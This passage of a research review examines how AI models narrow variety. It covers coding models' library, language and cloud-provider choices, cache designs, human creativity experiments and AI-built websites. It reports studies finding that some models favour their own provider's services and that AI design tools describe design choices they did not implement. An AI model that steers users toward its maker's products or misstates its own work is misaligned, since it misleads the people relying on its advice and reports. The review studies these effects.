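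Each model used between 32 and 39 libraries in total. The reference solutions used 34, so the count doesn't show that the models drew on an unusually narrow range. Twist and colleagues nevertheless consider it very few, because more than 7,000 Python libraries passed 100,000 downloads in July 2025.

The preference for older libraries is clearer. The models used pandas, a data library from 2010, in 58% of the tasks and never used Polars, a 2020 library with similar functions. For a web server, 88% of responses used Flask (2010) and 9% used FastAPI (2018). Twist and colleagues chose the newer libraries by how fast they gained stars, which are public bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub. Stars are an imperfect guide, and *ADK Arena* (2026) found that they diverge from downloads for several frameworks used to build AI agents. Twist and colleagues also didn't rerun the tasks with Polars,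 so they didn't measure whether using the older library made the results worse.

To test the choice of programming language, the researchers described five projects whose requirements made Python a poor fit, such as a trading platform that must react with very little delay. They had eight models write the initial code for each project 100 times. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a language known for speed and memory safety. On the trading platform, Python was the most common choice for seven of the eight models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly wrote Java.

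The models had the relevant knowledge, since they seldom put Python near the top when the researchers asked them to rank the best languages for each project. The language a model ranked first was the one it used most in only seven of the 40 combinations. A request for "initial code" might suggest a quick prototype, for which Python would be a sensible choice. The researchers also did not time the resulting programs. Even so, a user who asked for advice and then for code would usually have received code in a different language from the one the model ranked first.

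### What current coding agents choose

A coding agent is a model that can edit files and run commands, so it can add the library it chooses directly to a project. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, reports 810 responses from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 working in four starter projects. The requests, such as "add caching", covered 20 categories of tool and did not name a product. Amplifying sells private benchmarks to companies that make such tools.

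Stripe received all 21 picks for payments, and GitHub Actions received all 55 for automated building and testing. But the favourite was sometimes a newer product. For database access in JavaScript projects, Fable chose the newcomer Drizzle 13 times and the incumbent Prisma once.

Fable wrote its own code instead of choosing a product in 21% of cases, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same prompts. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, had already found custom code in 12 of the 20 categories with three earlier models. For caching, Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own code, but Fable did 57% of the time. In one case, Fable's stated reason was that a small application running as a single process didn't need Redis, the usual caching product. All 16 of Fable's custom caches came with a note naming Redis as the later replacement.

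These results make it seem less likely that current models, at least Anthropic's, generally prefer the oldest, best-documented tool. They don't affect the finding about Python, because each starter project was already written in a particular language. Amplifying recorded which tools Fable chose but didn't test whether others would have worked better.

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four current Claude and GPT agents a small web application to extend. The work involved six decisions, each with two equally acceptable options, such as whether to return an ID as a number or as text. Hidden tests accepted both options. When there was no relevant code to follow, all four agents favoured the same option for each decision.

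When the application consistently used the other option, the agents abandoned those defaults and followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials. The prompt had asked them to follow the project's conventions, so this result partly measures obedience to instructions. Adoption also depended heavily on where the examples were. It was 96% with three examples in files for the same feature, but 4% with three in files for a neighbouring feature. In a further test with two of the agents, a written rule that contradicted the existing code succeeded in 59 of 60 trials, and a code example without a rule succeeded in 38.

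A model's default therefore matters most at the start of a project, before there is code to imitate. This fits *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025), which found that agents contributing to real projects import a broad range of libraries and largely follow the habits of each language's users.

### Cache designs and textbook answers

Designing an algorithm leaves more room for invention than choosing a library, and its performance is easy to measure. A cache is a small, fast store for data that a program may need again, such as the photographs on a bakery's site. When the cache is full, the program must remove one item before it can add another. Three textbook rules decide which:

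- Least recently used (LRU) removes the item that has gone unused for longest.
- Least frequently used (LFU) removes the item with the fewest uses.
- First in, first out (FIFO) removes the item that entered earliest.

The best rule depends on the pattern of requests. If customers keep viewing one cake, LFU will tend to keep its photograph even after a burst of interest in other products, while FIFO will eventually remove it no matter how popular it is.

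In *MetaMuse*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 for new cache designs. GPT-4o turned every design into code, so differences in programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. A simulator then ran each program on 30 artificial sequences of requests and recorded its hit ratio, the share of requests served from the cache.

The researchers treated each design's 30 hit ratios as the coordinates of a point and assigned each of the 1,200 designs to the nearest established rule. In an invented example with only two sequences, suppose LRU scored 60% and 40%, and LFU scored 50% and 55%. A new design that scored 58% and 43% would be about 4 points from LRU and 14 from LFU, so it would be assigned to LRU. Unlike text embeddings, hit ratios don't change when the same rule is described in different words.

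The designs concentrated around LRU, LFU and FIFO. Some may have been more original than this suggests, since even an original design has a nearest neighbour. Showing the models their earlier designs made little difference to the concentration. The standard deviation of the clusters' shares, which would be zero if the clusters were the same size, fell from 0.14 to 0.11 for GPT-4o and stayed at 0.11 for the other two models.

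MetaMuse, which the researchers built in response, starts each design from four random English words. The model lists properties of the words, relates them to caching, combines the results into a design and writes the code. "Flower", for example, might suggest a ring of petals and then a circular store. The standard deviation fell to between 0.06 and 0.08, and the system produced roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as many distinct designs as other language-model methods. One of its best designs favoured items that had already survived many rounds of removal, an approach that the company's engineers had not considered obvious.

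MetaMuse's best design also performed better on 96 real workloads, with up to 9.9% fewer cache misses than the best designs from other model-based methods and up to 35.8% fewer than the human rules. The comparison with the human rules favors MetaMuse, because the researchers picked its best design from 350 candidates using the same 96 workloads. The comparison with the other model-based methods is fairer, because each of them also had 350 attempts.

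This is direct evidence that settling for familiar designs can reduce performance. It doesn't show that models are more conservative than people, and Ma, Liang and colleagues note that engineers often fall back on the same textbook rules.

### Preference for a provider's own services

A model might also favour a product because the company that built the model also makes the product. Popularity complicates the test, since a model from Amazon could choose Amazon's storage service simply because many programmers use it.

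Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, separate the two with a control group. They wrote 20 programming scenarios, such as storing files or translating text, for which several cloud companies offer comparable services. Ten models had ties to one of those companies, and three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had none. For each scenario, the bias is

share of the model's code that uses its own provider − share of the controls' code that uses that provider

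If the control models choose Amazon storage 50% of the time and Amazon's model chooses it 62% of the time, the bias is the difference, 12 percentage points. Subtracting the control rate removes the choices that any model might have made.

Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant preference for their own provider when answering a single prompt. The preference was usually stronger when the models worked as agents and wrote a ten-file project. The table gives the bias in percentage points for the three models with the largest effects and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose bias changed direction.

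| Model | Provider | Single prompt | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI and Microsoft | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | below zero | +16.3 |

Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not reliably reduce the bias. An early choice could also affect the rest of a project. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google accounted for 90.3% of its choices in four later files that did unrelated jobs. Four of the five models that could be compared with controls stayed with their own provider 30 to 47 percentage points more often than control models that had started with the same provider. Staying with one provider can be sensible because it means one account and one bill, but that reason also applies to the control models.

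Popularity can't easily explain this excess, though the controls may be biased too. The cause is unknown. A company may train its model on more of its own documentation, which could produce the same skew without any plan to promote its services. Catal and colleagues caution that their results don't prove intent or show that the chosen services are worse.

### The case for familiar tools

Equal use of every library would be a poor target because a popular library usually has better documentation, more maintainers and more users who have found its security flaws. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study of agents' library choices, rejects an even spread as its baseline because the candidates are rarely equally suitable.

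Models also use popular tools more reliably, which is a reason for them to prefer those tools. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang et al., 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming problems in each of nine languages. DeepSeek-V3 solved 80% at the first attempt in Python, 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket. Many of the failures in Erlang and Racket were programs that would not compile. Popularity doesn't explain everything, since the same model did better in Rust (71%) than in the more widely used C (68%).

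In a second experiment, three coding tools built applications with assigned sets of frameworks. Applications built with mainstream sets typically needed one or two rounds of correction, while those built with niche sets often needed five to ten. The paper's experiments mostly measure how well models use a technology that someone else chose, although Catal and colleagues cite it as evidence that models overlook equivalent but less popular libraries.

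With new and fast-changing libraries, models may also write code for versions of the interface that no longer exist. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites research in which this happened frequently. So a developer who wants working code soon may be right to accept the familiar tool, even if a newer one is faster.

However, established tools could lose some of their advantages. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) argues that developers who work through AI have less direct contact with the projects they depend on, and that many maintainers rely on this contact to earn a return on their work. A library could therefore lose the maintainers who keep it safe even as more people use it.

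### Looking for the feedback loop in adoption data

The main worry about familiar choices is that they reinforce themselves. Anders Hejlsberg, the lead architect of the programming language TypeScript, explains how in an interview quoted by InfoQ (2026): models write best in the languages they have seen most, so developers choose those languages, and new ones never accumulate the examples that would make models good at them.

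Gu and colleagues' results support the first step, at least for very rare languages. The later steps need evidence that AI changes what developers adopt. GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development* cites the growth of TypeScript, which gained 66% more contributors in a year and became the most used language on the site in August 2025. The article attributes this growth to TypeScript's explicit data types, which it says help developers catch a model's mistakes. This explanation is based on an interview with the head of GitHub's research group, and GitHub sells an AI coding assistant.

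The growth figures don't fit a simple loop in which the most common language grows fastest. According to It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*, JavaScript, one of the languages with the most existing code, grew by only 25%, compared with 49% for Python. GitHub also reports a 206% rise in shell scripts in AI-generated projects, which it attributes to developers letting AI write a language they dislike writing themselves. AI seems to have removed that obstacle to using shell.

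Concentration alone is weak evidence of an AI feedback loop. It's FOSS reports that six languages account for nearly 80% of new repositories, and *ADK Arena* found that five of 51 agent frameworks took more than 93% of downloads in April 2026. But both figures are snapshots, and *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) cites earlier research in which popular web frameworks and version-control tools already attracted most new users. Evidence for a loop would have to show the leaders increasing their lead faster than they did before.

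Differences between models offer a way to test whether agents' defaults drive adoption. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have the same training cutoff, yet in Amplifying's tests they chose the same tool only 80% of the time. For example, Fable almost always picked Drizzle for database access, while Opus sometimes picked Prisma. If defaults do drive adoption, Drizzle's share should rise faster in projects built with Fable than in similar projects built with Opus.

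Any effect may only now be growing large enough to measure. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of 17% of proposed code changes on GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, so most of the adoption figures above predate agents making many of the software choices.

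## Experiments with people who design with a model's help

People who design with a model can reject its suggestions, change them or combine them with their own ideas, so a repetitive model doesn't necessarily make their work repetitive. To find out whether it does, researchers randomly assign people to work on the same brief with or without a model's help. They then score each work for quality and measure how much the works within each group differ from one another. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the help and not from the kind of person who likes using models.

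Researchers need to measure both quality and variety because the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose ten owners design bakery pages alone. Clients rate every page 5 out of 10, and each page uses a different concept. Another ten owners design with a model. Clients rate every page 7, but seven pages share one concept and the other three each use a different one. The effective number of concepts in the second group is only about 2.6, compared with 10 in the first.

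### Better stories that are more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) found this pattern in short fiction. The researchers asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, one could request a three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and one could request up to five such ideas. Another 600 people each rated six stories without knowing which writers had access to the model.

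Access to five ideas raised the stories' rated novelty by 8.1% and their usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) by 9.0%. With one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%. Writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test gained the most, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser also measured how similar each story's embedding was to the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea raised similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72, so letting writers request more ideas did little to restore variety. Both increases are small, but each is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among stories written without help.

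The stories could be rated more novel even as they became more alike because each rater saw only six and judged them one at a time. A plot could seem new to a rater even if many other writers had received a similar idea. Doshi and Hauser liken the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using the model while the collection loses variety.

### Fixation on an example

Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues adapted Jansson and Smith's method in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024). Sixty people with some visual design experience had 20 minutes to sketch avatars for a kind, caring chatbot. All of them saw an example, a robot with 14 distinctive features. Twenty people had no further help, twenty could search Google Images, and twenty could use Midjourney V4. Midjourney is an image generator, so the results are only indirect evidence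 about language models.

Two raters counted how many of the robot's features reappeared in each sketch. According to the fitted statistical model, a typical sketch repeated about 24% of these features without help, 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney. The evidence that both tools increased copying is strong. But the difference between the tools is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, so the experiment doesn't show that generated pictures cause more fixation than pictures found online.

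The paper's abstract also reports that people who used Midjourney had fewer, less varied and less original ideas, but the evidence for this is weaker. The estimated probability that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches was only 76%, and the probability that it reduced their variety was 86%. Midjourney users drew 92 of the 277 sketches, almost exactly a third. Originality very probably fell, but only from about 0.86 to 0.83 on a scale where 1 means no other participant drew that kind of avatar.

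The prompts help explain the copying. Participants reused words from the brief, such as "kind" and "caring", in 44% of prompts and mentioned a robot or a chatbot in 57%. Midjourney often produced humanoid robots much like the example. When these pictures contained more of the example's features, the next sketch tended to contain more of them too (a correlation of 0.56).

Some participants avoided copying the example robot but then fixated on the images Midjourney generated. One typed "goddess" and drew three similar women's faces, all close to the generated images. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement". Counting the robot's features in the drawings does not detect it, because a woman's face shares few of them.

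### Similar ideas for different users

A group's work can lose variety even if nobody in it is fixated. If a model suggests the same ten ideas to every bakery owner, each owner has a varied list, but the lists are identical.

Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, measured the two effects separately. Their analysis covers 33 people, who suggested improvements to a stuffed toy and a jigsaw puzzle and imagined the consequences of impossible events, such as gravity becoming very weak. Each person used ChatGPT 3.5 for half the tasks. For the other half they used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with hints such as "Turn it upside down".

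People's ideas were closer to the average of everyone's ideas for the task with ChatGPT (a distance of 0.24) than with the cards (0.28). Each person's own ideas were about as varied with either tool. Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made the group's ideas more alike by suggesting similar things to different people, not by increasing fixation.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. With only 33 people, the study could easily have missed a modest increase in fixation. A person who copies a varied list from ChatGPT will also appear unfixated without having thought of any alternatives. And since nobody worked without a tool, the cards may have widened people's ideas instead of ChatGPT narrowing them. A review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, distinguishes fixation in individuals from lost diversity across outputs,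 and finds that the evidence doesn't show that a single mechanism causes both.

### The average across studies

The three experiments above are early, and two of them are small. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. A conference paper on the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a pooled effect of *d* = 0.334, meaning AI use raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen assisted work would score higher for similarity than an unassisted one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The effect remained when de Rooij and Biskjaer varied the analysis, and publication bias didn't explain it.

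Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport. There was no strong evidence that it differed among looser thinking exercises, writing and visual art. Most design briefs also define a problem, so the pooled figure may understate the effect on design.

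*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of collaboration between people and AI, pooled 1,955 effect sizes and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. At that difference, a person with AI would do better than one without about 65% of the time. But about 93% of the variation among the results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular design task.

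In 171 comparisons that included the AI working alone, people with AI also did worse, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone. A bakery owner who edits a model's page could therefore remove some of the polish that makes such pages alike without improving the page, and a skilled designer could do worse by following the model's advice.

### Ideas from the model or words from the model

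The effect on variety also depends on which parts of the work people leave to the model. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. On the second day, chance assigned each student to one of three ways of working:

- ChatGPT did everything, and the student only approved or rejected the results.
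- The student supplied the idea and the outline, and ChatGPT drafted and edited the story.
- The student and ChatGPT worked together throughout.

Stories were least varied in genre and content when ChatGPT did everything. The change in their quality from the first day was also 0.43 points worse, on a seven-point scale, than when students collaborated with ChatGPT throughout. All the students used ChatGPT on the second day, so the experiment compares ways of using it but can't isolate the effect of using it.

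Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, examined more ways of dividing the work between people and a model. They collected 4,400 short stories and scientific hypotheses, such as explanations for stars vanishing one by one from the sky. About 2,250 people took part, and the main model was Qwen3-235B.

They also worked out how variety should change as more people adopt a model. Let *x* be the share of people who use it, and let *D* be the average dissimilarity between two works. Two randomly chosen works both come from people working alone with probability (1 − *x*)², both from users of the model with probability *x*², and one from each with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The variety of the whole group is therefore

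*D*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)² *D*(alone) + *x*² *D*(assisted) + 2*x*(1 − *x*) *D*(one of each)

If the three dissimilarities are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.70 (invented numbers), the group's variety is 0.60 when nobody uses the model. It rises to about 0.63 when a quarter of people use it, returns to 0.60 when half do, and falls to 0.40 when everyone does. The first users add variety because their works differ more from non-users' works than those works differ from each other. An experiment that compares only full use with no use can't show this rise.

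In the experiment, variety generally fell as more people used a single model, and it fell fastest when they copied its answers. The exception was when the model supplied ideas and people wrote the final text. Even when everyone used the model this way, the hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and the stories were only slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and the model wrote the text, variety was lower for both hypotheses and stories.

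This result complicates Anderson and colleagues' explanation. If similar suggestions were enough to make people's work alike, variety should have fallen when the model supplied the ideas. People may have changed the ideas as they wrote, or asked for new ones until they found one they liked. Finished text leaves less room for this, as Anderson and colleagues also note about ChatGPT's complete-looking suggestions. But Nguyen and colleagues measured variety with embeddings, so some of the variety in the human-written texts may be in the wording rather than the ideas.

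In another experiment, with the newer GPT-5.4, participants could decline the help. Each kind of help was offered to 50 people, who wrote only hypotheses. The table gives the results for each group, including those who declined, relative to people working alone, who score 1.

| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Variety | Quality | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
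| A draft to edit | 53% | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Ideas to write from | 67% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The formula had predicted variety scores of 0.83, 0.91 and 1.04 for these rates of use, so letting people choose made little difference to variety. The option that best preserved variety had the lowest quality, but the 5% difference may be due to chance because the groups were so small.

Copying gave the best quality here, but Hosanagar and Ahn found that quality suffered when ChatGPT did everything. This may be because GPT-5.4 is far more capable than ChatGPT 3.5, and because a hypothesis of a sentence or two is easier to get right than a 1,000-word story. As models improve, people may have more reason to accept a finished answer, the kind of help that reduces variety most.

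### Western suggestions for Indian writers

The experiments above measured whether people's works became more alike, but not whether they moved toward a particular culture. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) measured both in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to see suggestions from GPT-4o, each up to ten words long, as they typed. The rest wrote unaided.

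GPT-4o had a clear Western default. Its first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. When the text already contained Indian context, the suggestions became Indian too, so the model was not contextually narrow in the sense used here.

The model's suggestions raised the average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic from 0.48 to 0.54. Texts also became more alike within each country, so some of the convergence may come from a style the model gave everyone. To find the direction of the change, Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted writers from one country with unassisted writers from the other. The suggestions moved Indian texts toward unassisted American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts toward unassisted Indian ones by 0.12.

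The asymmetry fits a shift toward American style, but both effects are small, and the analysis compares their sizes without directly testing the difference. The significance tests also treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although each writer appears in many pairs, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

A second test supports the main finding. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell which country a writer came from. It was correct for 90.6% of unaided texts and 83.5% of assisted ones. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been correct about 55% of the time. The email task didn't involve food, festivals or celebrities, so a change of topic can't explain that drop. Better grammar is also unlikely to explain it, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

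The evidence that people changed their topics is much weaker. Three Indian writers with suggestions chose sushi as a favourite food, and none without them did. The share of Indians who chose an Indian public figure was 54% without suggestions and 44% with them. These differences could easily be due to chance, since the groups had 24 and 36 people.

The paper's examples suggest a subtler change, in which an essay keeps its Indian subject but loses some of the details specific to it. One unaided essay about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while an assisted one ended with family gatherings, gifts, happiness and warmth. Much of the assisted essay could have described Christmas. Similarly, a Lagos bakery owner might replace a suggested sourdough with Agege bread but keep the sentences the model wrote around it.

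Indian writers also benefited less than Americans from the model's suggestions. About 53% of their finished text came from suggestions, compared with 42% for Americans, but each suggestion they accepted sped up their writing less. They changed suggestions in slightly more of their texts than Americans did.

The experiment is the main causal evidence that a model's cultural default can pass into its users' work, because it randomly assigned who saw the model's suggestions. The texts were short and personal, and users could not give the autocomplete tool instructions. A designer who can tell a chatbot about Lagos may be able to avoid more of the default, if she notices it.

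### Short tasks and older models

Most of these tasks took minutes. Anderson and colleagues allowed eight minutes per prompt, and assisted writers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment spent about three minutes on each text. A designer with several weeks can discard the first idea, and a client may reject a page that looks like a competitor's. Long projects could therefore restore some of the variety that short tasks lose, or reduce it further if people rely on the model at every step.

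In a week-long experiment reported in *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 people listed unusual uses for a product and devised new functions for products such as virtual-reality glasses every day. Half of them had ChatGPT's help, but only from the second day to the sixth. Their gain in creativity disappeared when they lost access, but their ideas remained more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of such a lasting effect, though only a few studies have tested for it.

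Many of these experiments used old models. Doshi and Hauser used GPT-4, and Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, published in November 2026, used ChatGPT 3.5. Newer models may well improve individual works more, but there is little reason to expect the loss of variety to disappear, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that newer models' answers are no more varied. Nguyen and colleagues' results with GPT-5.4 also suggest that the loss persists when people copy or edit the model's answers.

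The experiments also give everyone the same brief, whereas real bakery owners describe different shops and want different things, which should make their pages less alike than the works in an experiment. Participants lose nothing if their work resembles a stranger's, while a bakery may lose customers if its site looks like a nearby competitor's. Studies of published or student-built websites can capture more of these conditions, but without random assignment they can't as easily show that AI caused a change.

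## Field observation of websites and published research

Field studies examine work that people made for use outside a laboratory, such as a shop's website or a published scientific paper. The clients and tools are real, but most of these studies have no control group, so researchers have to estimate how similar the works would have been without AI.

### Websites before language models

Websites were becoming more alike well before chatbots could build them. In *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design* (2021), Goree, Crandall and colleagues collected 227,802 archived images of 10,482 websites, dating from 2003 to 2019. Their main sample was the homepages of large US companies, and they checked the results against heavily visited sites and Webby Award nominees. Their most detailed analysis used 100 company sites that the Internet Archive had saved at least every 15 days.

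The researchers compared screenshots by layout and by colour. The layout measure divides each page into nested blocks and adds up the changes needed to turn one arrangement into the other. The colour measure adds up the changes needed to match the area each colour covers. Among the 100 company sites, the average layout distance fell by 44% between 2010 and 2019, and the average colour distance fell by 32% between 2008 and 2019. Layouts also converged in the other two samples, but colours there became more varied.

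Goree and colleagues attribute much of the convergence to shared code libraries and the need to support mobile phones. Visual similarity rose with the overlap in sites' code libraries (correlation 0.77) and with the share of sites that supported phones (0.84). Neither correlation is strong evidence of a cause, since any two things that increase over the same years will be correlated.

Two sites that both used Bootstrap tended to have more similar layouts, but two that both used jQuery Tools tended to have more different ones, so a shared tool doesn't always lead to a shared design. In The Conversation, Goree suggests that libraries such as Bootstrap control the page layout and come with defaults that many sites keep.

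Showing that AI has made websites more alike requires evidence of a change beyond this earlier trend. A 44% fall over nine years is about 6% a year. At that rate, average layout distance would have fallen by another 18% between 2023 and 2026 even if nobody had used AI. But the trend may have slowed, because Goree and colleagues are confident only that it continued until at least 2016.

The homepages of large companies are also a poor place to look for an effect of AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of the web pages a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links, which include hair salons and pizza restaurants, and 11.6% on the most central sites. These figures cover text, not layout, but they suggest that researchers looking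 for AI's influence should include small businesses.

Some evidence suggests that text on the web is becoming less varied. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform and weirdly cheerful* describes a study of English-language websites that drew 33 monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025. The study's abstract, quoted in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026), links the rise in AI text to a fall in the variety of meaning but reports no significant fall in the variety of style. The web also changed in other ways during those months, so the link doesn't establish that AI caused the fall.

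### Student websites for 73 real businesses

*One Tool, One Taste* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) studied homepages that 73 graduate students built for 73 different businesses, including coffee houses, a veterinary clinic and a school in India. The students had to show their sites to someone from the business and to a potential customer, then make changes. They were graded partly on originality and told to avoid "generic AI aesthetics". At least one business, a pizza restaurant, adopted the student's site as its official website.

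The assignment strongly recommended Lovable, a service that builds websites from written requests, but allowed other AI tools. The analysis includes every suitable site, whichever tool the student used.

Boussioux and colleagues computed an embedding of each full-page screenshot and used a clustering program to group similar pages. The program put 64 of the 73 sites (88%) into six styles. The most common style, a large banner above a grid of uniform cards, appeared on 21 sites, including those of two IT firms, a barber and a credit-card rewards app. With other reasonable settings, the program produced between three and twelve groups.

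A business's sector explained only about a fifth of the uncertainty about its site's style, which is a possible sign of contextual narrowness.

Boussioux and colleagues mainly compare the effective number of designs, 12.0, with the effective number of business types, 21.6, and conclude that the businesses were roughly twice as diverse as the designs. The table adds three other effective numbers for the same 73 sites. The figure for sectors can be calculated from the number of businesses that the paper lists in each sector.

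| What is compared | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Businesses, in 31 types | 21.6 |
| Businesses, in nine sectors | 7.1 |
| Pages, in six styles | 6.0 |
| Whole pages, by image similarity | 12.0 |
| Tops of pages, by image similarity | 24.2 |

The gap between 21.6 for businesses and 12.0 for pages depends heavily on the method, so it doesn't show that AI halved the variety. The business figure is calculated as if different types of business had nothing in common, even a yoga studio and a weightlifting gym, while the page figure takes partial similarity into account. If two different types of business counted as 23% alike, the average similarity of two pages, the business figure would fall to about 10. The gap also nearly disappears with broader categories, at 7.1 for nine business sectors and 6.0 for six page styles.

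The tops of the pages varied more than the whole pages, which means that much of the similarity was in the parts a visitor has to scroll to see. Scores for crops of different sizes aren't strictly comparable, but two other measures of similarity show the same pattern.

Inter, the font Anthropic criticized in its post, was the main text font on half of the 72 sites that Boussioux and colleagues could check. About half used Playfair Display or Cormorant Garamond for headings. Colours also clustered, but mostly around warm earth tones and blue instead of the purple Anthropic described.

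Boussioux and colleagues acknowledge that they have no comparison group. The study therefore can't show how much of the similarity came from AI. The students shared an instructor, lectures, examples and a grading scheme, and some pasted text from the assignment into their prompts. The students may also have seen one another's sites, and promotional sites for small businesses tend to look alike however people make them.

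The study also cannot separate the model's habits from the templates and components that a platform adds. The difference matters for any remedy because a platform can replace its templates without retraining a model. Boussioux and colleagues plan to compare the student sites with older sites by professional designers and with sites from ordinary template builders. If the template sites are as similar to one another as the student sites are, AI would have continued an existing problem rather than created a new one.

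### Originality during the design process

Nine students recorded their screens and spoke their thoughts aloud while they worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the recordings and found 440 spoken judgments of the AI's output. Of these, 185 were about whether something worked, 154 about its appearance, 64 about its fit with the business and only 15 (3.4%) about originality. In 14 of the 54 rounds of prompting, the student spoke no judgment.

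In the eight rounds where the researchers could compare what students said with what they typed, students voiced 38 wishes but typed 27 of them into the tool. One wish they didn't type was to avoid AI-generated images. As sessions went on, students asked less often for new features and more often for small adjustments, such as a more "modern" look. The tool used its defaults for whatever the students left unspecified. Shin and colleagues likewise point to commercial pressures that encourage people without design training to accept default outputs.

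The nine volunteers may not be typical of the class, and the researchers had not finished checking the model's labels. A student can also care about originality without mentioning it while testing a button. In written reflections after the project, 48 of 78 students discussed originality or the generic look of AI output.

The clients didn't raise the issue either, though each had seen only one of the 73 sites. In the 65 reflections that described feedback sessions, owners mostly wanted accurate information and working links, customers pointed out usability problems, and nobody asked for a site that looked less like other sites.

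In a survey, students' satisfaction, sense of control and rating of their site's quality had almost no correlation with how distinctive the site was (0.00 to 0.13). With at most 58 responses, the survey could have been too small to detect a weak relationship. Boussioux and colleagues call the students' position "authored ignorance", meaning that they felt they had directed the design but couldn't see how common it was. The survey had no question about how original students thought their sites were, so it doesn't show that they misjudged this.

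### Design explanations and the pages they describe

AI tools often explain their design choices in professional language, which could persuade a client that a generic page was tailored to the business. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) checked such explanations against the finished pages. The researchers gave 24 tasks to ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt, all with default settings. People use these tools for real projects, but the researchers wrote the briefs and there were no clients.

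From each explanation, the researchers extracted every claim specific enough to check, such as a promise of a three-column grid or of tabs that work from the keyboard. They ignored vague claims, such as "user-friendly". Two evaluators then compared the claims with the page, and the score was

(claims fully implemented + ½ × claims partly implemented) / all claims

The average score was 0.75, with tools ranging from 0.53 for Firebase Studio to 0.87 for Claude. Scores were lowest, at 0.66, on interaction-focused tasks such as booking a table. The paper summarises the average by saying that roughly a quarter of the stated reasoning was not implemented. But a tool would also score 0.75 if it fully implemented half its claims and partly implemented the rest.

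A tool can score highly by proposing a standard layout and then producing it, even if the page doesn't suit its users. The researchers therefore also gave each brief two design requirements that were implied only by details about the users and their situation. The tools met 54% of these requirements overall, but on the interaction tasks, four of the five tools met at most 6%.

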